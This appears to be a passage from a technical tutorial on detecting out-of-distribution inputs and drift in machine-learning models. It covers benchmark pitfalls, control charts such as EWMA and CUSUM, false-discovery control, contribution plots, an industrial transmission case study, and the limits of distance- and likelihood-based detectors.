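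Tuning can inflate such scores. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to normal images and example OOD images. One test then used held-out OOD images from a collection the detector had been fitted to, and the other used OOD images from a collection it had never been fitted to. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
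|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary statistics | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

When the detector was fitted with a weight for every feature, it mostly learned to recognise particular image collections. On CIFAR-100, this made it worse on new collections than a score with no fitted parameters. Testing on randomly held-out images would have hidden the problem, so an engineer who tunes on OOD examples should hold out a whole site or fault type for testing. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated tuning images did not inflate the results in this way.

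### Faults in the test images

Some images in OOD test sets show objects from the classes the model was trained on. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from Places showed an object from an ImageNet class, as did 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. The OpenOOD benchmark uses SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet.

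A detector that accepts 95% of normal images should also accept about 95% of these mislabelled ones. Therefore, even a perfect detector would appear to miss about 40% of OOD images on SSB-hard. The mislabelling also penalises better networks. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network correctly recognised the oranges in the background, so its high confidence counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the picture for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to count as a correct detection.

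Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner collection, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images themselves. They also made simple artificial images to imitate problems such as a camera failure. Many detectors did poorly on these, including some that did well on natural photographs, so they are worth adding to any test.

Another fault is that OOD images often differ from normal ones in style as well as content, so a detector may respond to the style alone. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reduced this difference by taking 31,807 images of 637 other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet's own classes came from. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors. In the last column, the detector must separate correctly classified ImageNet images from both images of new classes and misclassified ImageNet images.

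| Method | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

ViM and ASH clearly beat the simple class probability on OpenImage-O, but their advantage disappeared when the style was similar. The class probability was best for finding failures, as confidence-based scores were on medical images.

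Yang and colleagues also suggest testing the detector on an untrained network, which requires no OOD data from the intended use. An untrained network has learned nothing about what is normal, so the detector should perform at chance. But several detectors consistently rated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as normal.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found OOD images in ImageNet itself. They started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They judged that 655 images showed objects from outside ImageNet's classes and that 962 showed a known class, and they left the rest undecided.

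Among combinations of eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the best missed 64% of the 655 images at a 5% false alarm rate. Methods that compare images with text missed at least 51%. These images are much harder than typical OOD inputs because the people who built ImageNet had mistaken them for normal ones. They are useful for testing whether a detector catches subtle differences, but the miss rates are a poor estimate of everyday performance.

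A pretrained network may already have learned the supposedly new classes in a test. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls inputs from such classes PT-OOD. SSB-hard, for example, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, a labeled collection that developers often use to pretrain image classifiers. For a network pretrained this way, a high score on SSB-hard doesn't show that the detector would flag an object new to the network. Unpublished images from the user's own site, or images taken after pretraining ended, are a safer test.

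### The invisible gorilla effect

Even a clean test can mislead if it covers only one version of a fault. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled 11,355 public images by the colour of the artefacts in them. Most were photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts in view. They trained classifiers on photographs without such artefacts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. They left out CLIP and similar models, whose training data probably include these public images.

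The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though lesions are reddish and black ink looks less like them. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

The photographs with red artefacts might have differed from the others in some way besides colour. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

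The classifier had to examine the heart, which is bright in chest X-rays, and the Mahalanobis distance detected small bright squares better than dark ones. After the classifier was retrained on X-rays with darkened hearts, the Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better.

In the tests on skin photographs, the AUROC of feature-based detectors fell by an average of 7.1 points when the artefact did not resemble a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based on the classifier's confidence. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in artefact colour tended to lie along principal components with high variance. T² divides by that variance, so even a large change of colour may add little to T². Removing the five components most sensitive to colour reduced the drop in AUROC for several detectors. Varying the colours during training did not reliably help.

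The missed artefacts also lowered accuracy, by 9 points on photographs with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink. An engineer testing for an artefact should therefore vary its colour and brightness, even if the detector catches the first version easily.

### A test on pathology slides

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of testing detectors separately on each kind of shift in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. Their in-distribution slides came from the two most common types of non-small cell lung cancer. They compared 40 existing detectors with their own, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides from five sources. ZIO uses a pretrained pathology model to compare each slide with a text description and one example slide of each cancer type.

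The table gives results for five kinds of OOD slide. The last two columns show the share of OOD slides missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

| OOD slides | Expected difficulty | AUROC, ZIO | Missed by ZIO | Missed by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different stain | Very far | 99.96% | 0.1% | 53% |
| Brain cancer | Far | 99% | 5% | 33% |
| Colon cancer | Near | 99% | 7% | 31% |
| Pancreatic cancer | Near | 97% | 19% | 51% |
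| Breast cancer | Near | 95% | 23% | 42% |

The expected difficulty did not always predict how many slides ZIO missed. It missed 38% of uterine cancer slides, which Kahya and colleagues had classed as far out-of-distribution. For colon cancer, classed as near out-of-distribution, it missed 6% and 7% of the slides from two sources but 22% of those from a third. A test therefore needs separate figures for each disease and each slide source.

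The results also show that miss rates can differ even when AUROC is the same. A version of ZIO that uses only the text descriptions had an AUROC of 91% for both breast and pancreatic cancer slides from one source, but it missed 37% of the breast slides and 46% of the pancreatic ones.

Rare lung cancers were the hardest to detect of the shifts within the lung, with an AUROC of 87% for ZIO and 80% for the Mahalanobis distance. They are also among the most likely OOD inputs for a lung cancer classifier, so these scores are more relevant to a hospital than the near-perfect score for a different stain.

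### Leaving out the boundary in regression

Regression models have no classes to hold out, and a random split places most test records among the training records. *Beyond Limits* (Garcia and Naets, 2025) proposes leave-boundary-out validation, which holds out records at the edge of the data and uses them to choose a model's settings. Garcia and Naets tried it in four applications from mechanical, process and materials engineering. Models chosen this way were usually simpler and consistently extrapolated better than those chosen with a typical split, but they predicted somewhat less well within the data.

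An engineer can use the same split to test a detector. They fit the model and the detector to the inner records, then check how many outer records the detector flags and how large the model's prediction errors are on those records. If T² is the statistic under test, the engineer shouldn't use it to choose the outer records, because it would then flag them almost by definition. They can instead choose the records with the highest temperature or the lowest cement content. Such records may still follow the usual correlations, so testing SPE also requires a fault that breaks those correlations, such as the shuffled variable.

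The errors on the outer records also help set limits for an optimiser. If they stay small up to a T² of 20 and then rise steeply, the engineer has a reason to limit the search to a T² of about 20.

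## Running the monitor and acting on its alarms

At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that screens 100,000 inputs a day raises about 1,000 false alarms. If 50 of the inputs are OOD and the detector catches 90% of them, only about 4% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%. A conformal limit that strict needs more than 2,200 calibration inputs, and the detector would miss more OOD inputs with it.

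Process engineers often describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of inputs until it signals. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, note that while the process is normal, the average run length of a chart that judges each input separately is the reciprocal of its false alarm rate. A 1% rate therefore gives a false alarm every 100 inputs on average, or every 86 seconds at 100,000 inputs a day. Individual runs vary a lot, with about 10% ending within ten inputs and about 5% lasting beyond 300.

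After a real change, the average run length is the average delay before detection. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.9, T² flagged 5%, 29% or 95% of inputs when one sensor read 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations too high, so the average delays are about 20, 3.5 and 1 inputs.

### Limiting false discoveries in a batch

If alarms can wait until the end of the day, the operator can control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of flagged inputs that are in fact normal, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it a natural measure of error when there are many inputs to test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it as follows:

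1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the m inputs in the batch.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi/m, where α is the target rate.
4. Flag the i inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, the target is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.5% and 6%, with the rest above 10%. The procedure compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, and flags three inputs. A fixed 1% limit would have flagged only two. On a day when every input is normal, any flag is a false discovery, so the procedure flags nothing on at least 90% of such days. If such a day had 100,000 inputs, the fixed limit would flag about 1,000 of them.

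The p-values in a batch depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it is. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works despite this dependence, although its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Fisher's test, which an operator might use to check whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, is unreliable under this dependence. For a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm on about 20% of normal batches.

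Large batches also need large calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%. For a batch of 100,000 and a 10% target, the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 1,000 inputs have that p-value. About 100 normal inputs would have it, and the batch contains only 50 OOD inputs, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. With 19,999 calibration inputs, only 50 inputs need to have the smallest p-value. About five of them would be normal, so about 45 of the 50 OOD inputs would have to score above every calibration input.

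### Single strange inputs and slow drift

A limit on each input works well for a typing error or a corrupted image, but poorly for a sensor that slowly loses its calibration, because each reading may look ordinary even though they are all slightly too high. Two kinds of chart accumulate evidence across readings. Both start from a statistic x, standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs.

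The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new value with the previous average:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}.

The smaller λ is, the more weight the chart gives to older inputs. The last three inputs carry about half the weight when λ = 0.2, compared with the last 69 when λ = 0.01.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the amounts by which values exceed an allowance k and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

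C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k).

In the following series, a sensor starts reading too high at the fourth input. The limits are 3 for a single value, 1 for the EWMA with λ = 0.2, and 5 for the CUSUM with k = 0.5. On normal, independent data, each chart averages more than 700 inputs before a false alarm.

| Input | Value | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
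| 3 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | **1.16** | **6.2** |

No single value comes close to 3, but both accumulating charts signal at the tenth input. On average, the single-value limit takes 44 inputs to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-value limit is slightly faster, at 2 inputs compared with about 2.6. An engineer who expects both small and large shifts can run the single-value limit and the CUSUM together.

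With several variables, it is better to average the vectors of measurements or scores before computing T². Random deviations in different directions then cancel, while a steady shift in one direction remains. The averaged vector varies less than a single vector, so this T² needs its own limit, set from normal records in their original time order.

### Autocorrelated data

These run lengths assume independent inputs, but successive factory readings are often autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles the ones before it. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components*, simulated the effect of ignoring this. They fitted PCA to 500 normal records, set the usual limits and ran each setting 10,000 times.

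With five variables, an autocorrelation of 0.9 in all of them raised the average run length between false alarms from 417 to 603 for T² and from 489 to 648 for SPE. Autocorrelation also slowed detection, though much less for large shifts. With two variables, T² took an average of 6.3 records to detect a shift of one standard deviation in one variable when the data were independent, and 39.8 when both variables had an autocorrelation of 0.9.

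One reason is that alarms come in bunches. If each record resembles the one before, T² tends to stay on the same side of its limit from one record to the next. The average wait for the first alarm can therefore grow even when the share of records above the limit stays the same.

Accumulating charts can make the opposite error and raise false alarms when successive values are correlated, because a run of similar values looks like a shift. If the values in the series above had an autocorrelation of 0.9, the EWMA would have 2.5 times its usual standard deviation and would be above its limit about 11% of the time on normal data.

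Autocorrelation can also change the PCA model. Vanhatalo and Kulahci started with two variables whose random disturbances had a correlation of 0.9. When only one variable was autocorrelated, the correlation between the variables themselves fell to 0.39, and the first component explained 70% of the variance instead of 95%. In some of the five-variable simulations, PCA needed all five components to explain 90% of the variance, which left no residual for calculating SPE.

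As a remedy, Kourti and MacGregor describe adding earlier values of each variable to the input, so that PCA also captures how the variables change over time. Vanhatalo and Kulahci caution that this makes the model more complex and the causes of alarms harder to find, and that the scores remain autocorrelated. Other options are to monitor the residuals of a time-series model or adjust the limits for each process, but both take more work.

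### Control charts for neural networks

Malinovskaya and colleagues applied a control chart to the features of a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 90% accuracy. For each new image, they measured how central its features were among those of reference images of the predicted class. The chart signalled if the image ranked among the outermost 5%. One of their measures of centrality ranks images in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

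The chart detected 73–93% of the images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, depending on the measure and the number of reference images. But it also signalled on 30–54% of normal test images instead of the intended 5%. Misclassified images explain only part of the excess. About 92% of them caused a signal, but they made up less than 10% of the test images, and the chart signalled on 25–49% of correctly classified images.

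The choice of reference images probably explains much of the rest. Malinovskaya and colleagues chose the training images with the highest class probabilities, so they were more typical than new images would be. With the Mahalanobis measure, increasing the reference sample from 2,000 to 4,000 images per class reduced the false alarm rate from 51% to 34%, but detection also fell from 92% to 79%. Setting the limit from held-out images would have brought the false alarm rate close to 5% but reduced detection further.

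### When the inputs stay normal but the answers change

Suppose a supplier changes the chemistry of its cement, and the concrete plant doesn't record that chemistry. The recipes look the same as before, so T², SPE and the model's own uncertainty don't change, but the predicted strengths are now wrong. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020, *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*). To detect it, the plant needs measured outcomes, in this case the actual strengths of the concrete.

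Checking whether the model's error rate has risen can miss concept drift, because drift can leave that rate unchanged. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, with default rates of 40% and 60%. Its model predicts repayment for the first group and default for the second, so it is wrong 40% of the time. If the default rates rise to 60% and 80%, the model is wrong for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, which still averages 40%. An updated model would predict default for both groups and be wrong only 30% of the time.

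Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the score vector, which is unrelated to PCA scores. For each labelled record, it gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make the observed outcome more likely. These vectors average zero over the data used to fit an ordinary maximum-likelihood model, because otherwise different parameters would fit better. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the vectors for new records start to point in a common direction.

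In linear regression, the score vector is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the inputs. If a model starts to predict too low on hot days and too high on cold days, its average error may still be zero, but the average of error times temperature will not be.

The monitoring procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the first part of a stable set of labelled records.
2. Compute the score vectors for the later part, smooth them with an EWMA and compute T² from the result.
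3. Set the limit at a high percentile of these T² values.
4. Continue the chart with new records as their outcomes arrive.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix from the first part, so that the limit comes from separate data. They take the mean from the later part because, if it came from the first, any drift between the two parts would raise the limit and make the chart less sensitive. When a network has too many parameters for the covariance matrix to be inverted, they suggest monitoring only some of the parameters or adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

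An alarm based on outcomes cannot come until those outcomes are measured. Concrete plants usually test strength after 28 days, so a chart of the inputs may reveal some changes earlier.

### Finding the variable behind an alarm

T² and SPE each reduce many variables to one number, so an alarm doesn't identify the cause. A contribution plot divides the statistic among the variables. For SPE, the contribution of variable k is its squared residual. For T², Centofanti gives a formula that amounts to

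x_k × (t₁p_{k1}/λ₁ + t₂p_{k2}/λ₂ + …),

where x_k is the variable's standardised deviation from the mean, each t is a score, each λ is the variance of that score, and each p is the variable's weight in the component. These contributions add up to T². Some variables normally contribute more than others, so Centofanti compares each contribution with a high percentile of its values on normal records. In the ferry data, this linked one voyage's high T² to unusual crosswinds.

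Kourti and MacGregor give an example from a simulated polyethylene reactor in which deposits build up on the walls of the first zone. SPE crossed its limit as soon as this fouling began, before laboratory measurements of the product were available. The largest contributions came from the temperatures of the mixture leaving the first zone and the coolant in that zone's jacket. Together they suggested poor heat transfer, which would lead an operator to suspect fouling. When each zone had its own pair of charts, only the first zone's charts signalled. Kourti and MacGregor caution that contribution plots narrow down the possible causes but do not prove which one is responsible.

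A contribution plot can also point to the wrong variable, because a fault in one variable spreads to the residuals of others, an effect called smearing. Suppose three sensors respond to the load on a machine. For each unit of extra load, sensor A rises by 6, B by 2 and C by 3, and this pattern is the only component in the PCA model. Sensor A now reads 4.9 too high while the load is average. PCA models most of the error as extra load and reconstructs the readings as 3.6, 1.2 and 1.8 above average. The residuals are 1.3 for A, −1.2 for B and −1.8 for C, so C has the largest residual even though the fault is in A.

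| Sensor | Squared residual | Fall in SPE if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 1.69 | 6.37 |
| B | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| C | 3.24 | 3.97 |

C has the largest contribution in the contribution plot, even though it works perfectly. The last column shows the reconstruction-based contribution, which Alcala and Qin proposed in 2009 as a remedy. For each variable in turn, the engineer finds the value that would minimize SPE and calculates how far SPE would fall. This drop equals the variable's squared residual divided by the share of a change in that variable that PCA leaves in the residual. That share is 27% for A, 92% for B and 82% for C.

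Correcting A removes the entire SPE of 6.37, and no other correction can remove more. If only one variable is faulty and ordinary variation is negligible, correcting that variable always reduces the SPE at least as much as correcting any other. Ties occur when, for example, total cholesterol must equal HDL plus LDL and one of the three is wrong, because changing any of them restores the balance. The engineer then needs another measurement to find the error.

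### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on the pattern of alarms and on what the system does with the predictions.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated alarm | A typing error or a rare case | Withhold the prediction or pass the input to a person |
| Repeated alarms traced to one variable | A failed sensor | Switch to a model that doesn't use the sensor until someone repairs it |
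| A gradual rise on an accumulating chart | Ageing equipment or a changing population | Collect outcomes for recent inputs and check whether errors have grown |
| Normal inputs but a signal from the score vectors | Concept drift | Collect outcomes from after the change and refit the model |

A controller can't withhold its output, so it needs a fallback such as manual operation or a fixed safe setting. When collecting outcomes, the engineer should include a random sample of inputs that did not set off an alarm. Without that sample, the engineer can't estimate how many problems the monitor misses.

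Refitting too readily can hide the problem. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a day. With a fixed reference, its average reading reaches a three-sigma limit after 30 days. If software recomputes the mean and standard deviation every night from the last 30 days, the reference follows the drift. Even after 100 days, when the sensor is off by 10 of its original standard deviations, its average reading is about 1.2 recomputed standard deviations from the recomputed mean. To prevent this, the engineer can keep the original reference and compare each new one with it before using the new one.

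Malinovskaya and colleagues leave open the question of when to add recent data to the reference without contaminating it with OOD inputs. Before refitting, Zhang and colleagues run their chart over the candidate training records in time order and discard the stretch affected by drift. They then refit the model and repeat the process until the remaining records look stable. If the drift is gradual or seasonal, adding a variable that explains it may work better than discarding data. Refitting a network changes its features, so the engineer also needs new limits.

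### Testing transmissions at Ford

In *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Ford monitored truck and car transmissions at the end of the production line. Each transmission goes through five test phases, and each phase has its own T² chart based on kernel PCA. To get an overall false alarm rate of 0.27%, the researchers used the Šidák correction, which gives each phase a rate of about 0.054%. A conformal limit at that rate would need more than 1,800 calibration units, but they had 387 and used a formula that assumes normally distributed data.

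The researchers started with 502 transmissions from three days of production and had 472 after removing rejected units and incomplete tests. In 85 of these, the torque converter's outlet pressure stayed nearly constant during the test. The researchers and the company concluded that these units needed investigation and left them out of the reference. If this behavior turns out to be a second normal operating mode, the monitor could raise false alarms on nearly a fifth of production.

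A unit can set off alarms in several phases, so the researchers also rank the units by severity. For each alarm, they divide T²'s excess over its limit by that limit. They then add up the results for each unit, with a weight for each phase. Inspectors can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time.

Nobody had reliable labels for these five phases, so the researchers measured accuracy on another one, Phase 90, with a separate chart for each of its steps. They flagged 16 of 3,174 transmissions. Three had warranty claims or earlier fault records, and Ford's experts judged that seven more deserved a flag. About 63% of the alarms were therefore real, far more than the 4% in the opening example. Serious faults were more common here, and the threshold flagged only 0.5% of units.

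The reported recall (detection rate) of 100% is much weaker evidence, because the experts labelled only units that the new method had flagged, so the calculation leaves out any fault it missed. In describing the data, the researchers also report four confirmed faults in this set, but only three appear among the flagged units. Ford's existing model flagged four of the same 16 units, three of them correctly. Its recall of 30% comes from the same selected group, so the comparison favours the new method.

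In a second set of 1,545 transmissions, one flagged unit had a T² of 1,542.99. If all 1,545 were used for fitting, the maximum possible value is 1,543.00. A unit this close to the maximum accounts by itself for almost all the variation in some direction. Even when such units are flagged, they can hide milder faults, so robust estimates would be safer.

The researchers plan to adjust the phase weights as warranty claims arrive, and to count a transmission as normal if it has no claim after, for example, a year. They intend to learn from every unit sold, including those the monitor passed. But their update formula multiplies each phase's weight change by an indicator that is zero when that phase raised no alarm, so a warranty claim on a transmission that passed every phase would not change the weights.

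## When distance and prediction error disagree

An engineer who rejects an input because its T² or SPE is high usually assumes that the model predicts distant inputs worse than nearby ones. Neither statistic uses the true output, so neither can confirm this assumption. It holds on average in some fields, but a model can still be accurate on inputs far from its training data or badly wrong on inputs close to it.

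### Where error rises with distance

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mapmaking. Ecologists train models on field samples and then predict, say, soil properties for a whole continent, including places whose climate resembles none of the samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its average error matches its cross-validation error, which comes from repeatedly leaving out part of the training data and predicting it. They find the area as follows:

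1. Standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
2. For each place on the map, find the distance to the nearest training record.
3. Divide this by the average distance between training records to get a dissimilarity index.
4. Compute the index for each training record too, ignoring records from the same cross-validation group.
5. Accept the places whose index is no higher than the 95th percentile of the training values.

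Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks for Europe. They computed the true values everywhere from real climate data and trained a random forest on 25 to 100 sampled places. Inside the area, the error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one example, where the true values ranged from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Disagreement among the trees did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

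These simulations favour the method. Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile because it gave the best match on the same 972 tasks. The true values also depended entirely on the climate variables, so gaps in the data caused most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the variables predict the outcome poorly. A single isolated training record can make its surroundings look safe, so their software now also counts the training records within the limit. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes this addition.

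Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, looked for the same link in real measurements of materials. Their dissimilarity measure is

d = 1 − (density of training data at the input) / (highest density at any training record),

so d is 0 where the data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero. They tested four types of model on four sets of materials data and one synthetic dataset, and left out whole clusters of records to obtain distant test cases.

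They sorted the test records into ten groups by d. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a cut-off on d perfectly separated the groups that the model predicted better than a constant guess of the mean from those it predicted worse. But they chose each cut-off using the same ten groups they tested it on, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

Individual predictions were harder to sort. The table gives the results for random forests. A "good" prediction has a smaller error than the average error from always guessing the mean.

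| Data | Good predictions overall | Good predictions among those accepted | Share of good predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Synthetic data | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

On the last three datasets, the cut-off accepted almost every prediction. Schultz and colleagues had chosen it to balance the last two columns, and a stricter cut-off would have rejected too many good predictions. On all five datasets, d still ranked predictions better than chance, so a user who mainly wants to avoid bad predictions could set a lower cut-off.

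Results are less encouraging on *MOOD* (2026), a newer materials benchmark that covers 264 settings. Even the best detector of each family was only slightly better than chance on average. Using the detectors to choose which predictions to withhold gave at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. The detectors' AUROC was higher where the shift increased the prediction error more, so some of the undetected shifts may have increased the error only slightly.

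An engineer can check whether error grows with distance by sorting held-out records by their distance from the training data and plotting the average error for each tenth. If the line is flat, distance is a weak predictor of that model's accuracy, at least over the range of distances in the held-out records.

### Accurate far from the data

A model whose structure matches the true relation can extrapolate well. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to 100 records of concrete strength and one standardised, normally distributed variable x. The true relation is also linear, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 MPa. At x = 10, T² is 100, far above any reasonable limit. The leverage there is 1/100 + 100/99 = 1.02, so the standard error of the fitted value is about 1 MPa, about the same as the noise in a single measurement. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.1 MPa, but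 T² is still 100.

Suppose the true relation also contains a slight curve, 0.05 × (x² − 1) MPa. Among the training records, this term has a standard deviation of only 0.07 MPa, too small to detect in 100 noisy records. At x = 10, it adds 4.95 MPa, so the line is wrong by about 5 MPa at the same T². The engineer can tell the two cases apart only with new measurements at large x or outside knowledge, such as a physical law. Meyer and Pebesma likewise treat a high dissimilarity index as a sign that the error is unknown, not that it is large.

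Distance also exaggerates the risk when it includes variables that hardly affect the output. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 when variables were weighted by importance and 0.62 when they were not. On the diffusion data, Schultz and colleagues separated good predictions from bad ones somewhat better with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

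A distance limit is probably too strict if the outcomes later show that prediction errors were no larger on flagged inputs than on accepted ones.

### Wrong close to the data

A model can also fail near its training data because it has learned too little from them. Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outputs of their synthetic dataset so that the inputs no longer predicted them. At every distance from the training data, the model then did worse than guessing the mean. A missing variable, such as the unrecorded chemistry of the cement, has a similar but milder effect. Overconfident classifiers and concept drift also cause errors close to the data.

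If a model's error is large even on the held-out records nearest to the training data, and it predicts them little better than the mean would, a tighter distance limit won't help. The model needs better inputs or more informative data.

### Feature collapse

A neural network can map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. T² and the feature residual are then both small, even though the input itself is far from the training data.

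Suppose two inputs, a and b, are almost equal throughout the training data, and the true output is a². A network could learn the single feature z = a + b and predict (z/2)², which is accurate on the training data. The points (1, 1) and (6, −4) both give z = 2, so the network predicts 1 for both, although the correct output for (6, −4) is 36. No statistic computed from z can distinguish them. PCA on the original inputs would give (6, −4) an SPE of 50, because its values of a and b are far apart.

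The classifier that could not distinguish dogs from cats shows the same effect, because it could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. Autoencoders that reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well have a similar weakness.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict the effect of a control action. Suppose that for each unit of change in the action, the true outcome changes by at least 1 but the model's prediction changes by at most 0.1. If the model predicts the outcome of a familiar action exactly, then for an action 4 units away, the true outcome differs by at least 4 and the prediction by at most 0.4, so the prediction is wrong by at least 3.6. A detector that uses only the predicted outcome may well accept this action because the prediction has changed so little.

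The sign of feature collapse is an input whose features look ordinary but which either has a high SPE on the raw measurements or lies far from the training data in the features of a frozen pretrained network. If examples of the new kind are available, the engineer can also train a linear classifier to separate their features from normal ones. If the classifier fails on held-out examples, the network's features probably don't preserve the difference. If it succeeds where T² fails, the features contain the difference, but T² gives it too little weight.

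### The likelihood paradox

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and assigns each input a likelihood, which is the input's probability density under the model. Checking for low likelihoods can fail to detect extrapolation, because inputs unlike the training data sometimes receive high ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of street numbers than to the photographs. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) describes the same problem in a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

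OOD images can have a higher probability density than normal images if they have less contrast. Suppose that in normal images, the 3,072 numbers that make up a 32 by 32 pixel colour image are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that OOD images have the same mean but a variance of 0.5. T², which here is the sum of the squared numbers, then averages 3,072 for normal images, with a standard deviation of 78, and 1,536 for OOD images. The log density is a constant minus half of T², so it is on average 768 higher for the OOD images. An upper limit on T² would accept almost all of the OOD images, but a lower limit would easily detect them.

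*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) connects the paradox to entropy, a measure of how varied a collection is. For any collection of inputs,

average log-likelihood = −(entropy of the inputs) − (divergence from the model),

where the divergence measures how badly the model describes the collection. A collection with little variety can therefore have a high likelihood even if the model describes it badly. In the example, the lower entropy adds 1,065 to the average log-likelihood and the divergence subtracts 297, which leaves the difference of 768.

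Other explanations are compatible with this one. The 2018 paper suggests that the models capture low-level statistics of images rather than their meaning. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always received the highest likelihoods, and that correcting for complexity made the models effective detectors. The 2021 paper on clothing and digits compares the models to file compressors. A model that gives an image a high likelihood can compress it well, and a good compressor should also work on new kinds of image, whereas a detector needs to give those images low likelihoods.

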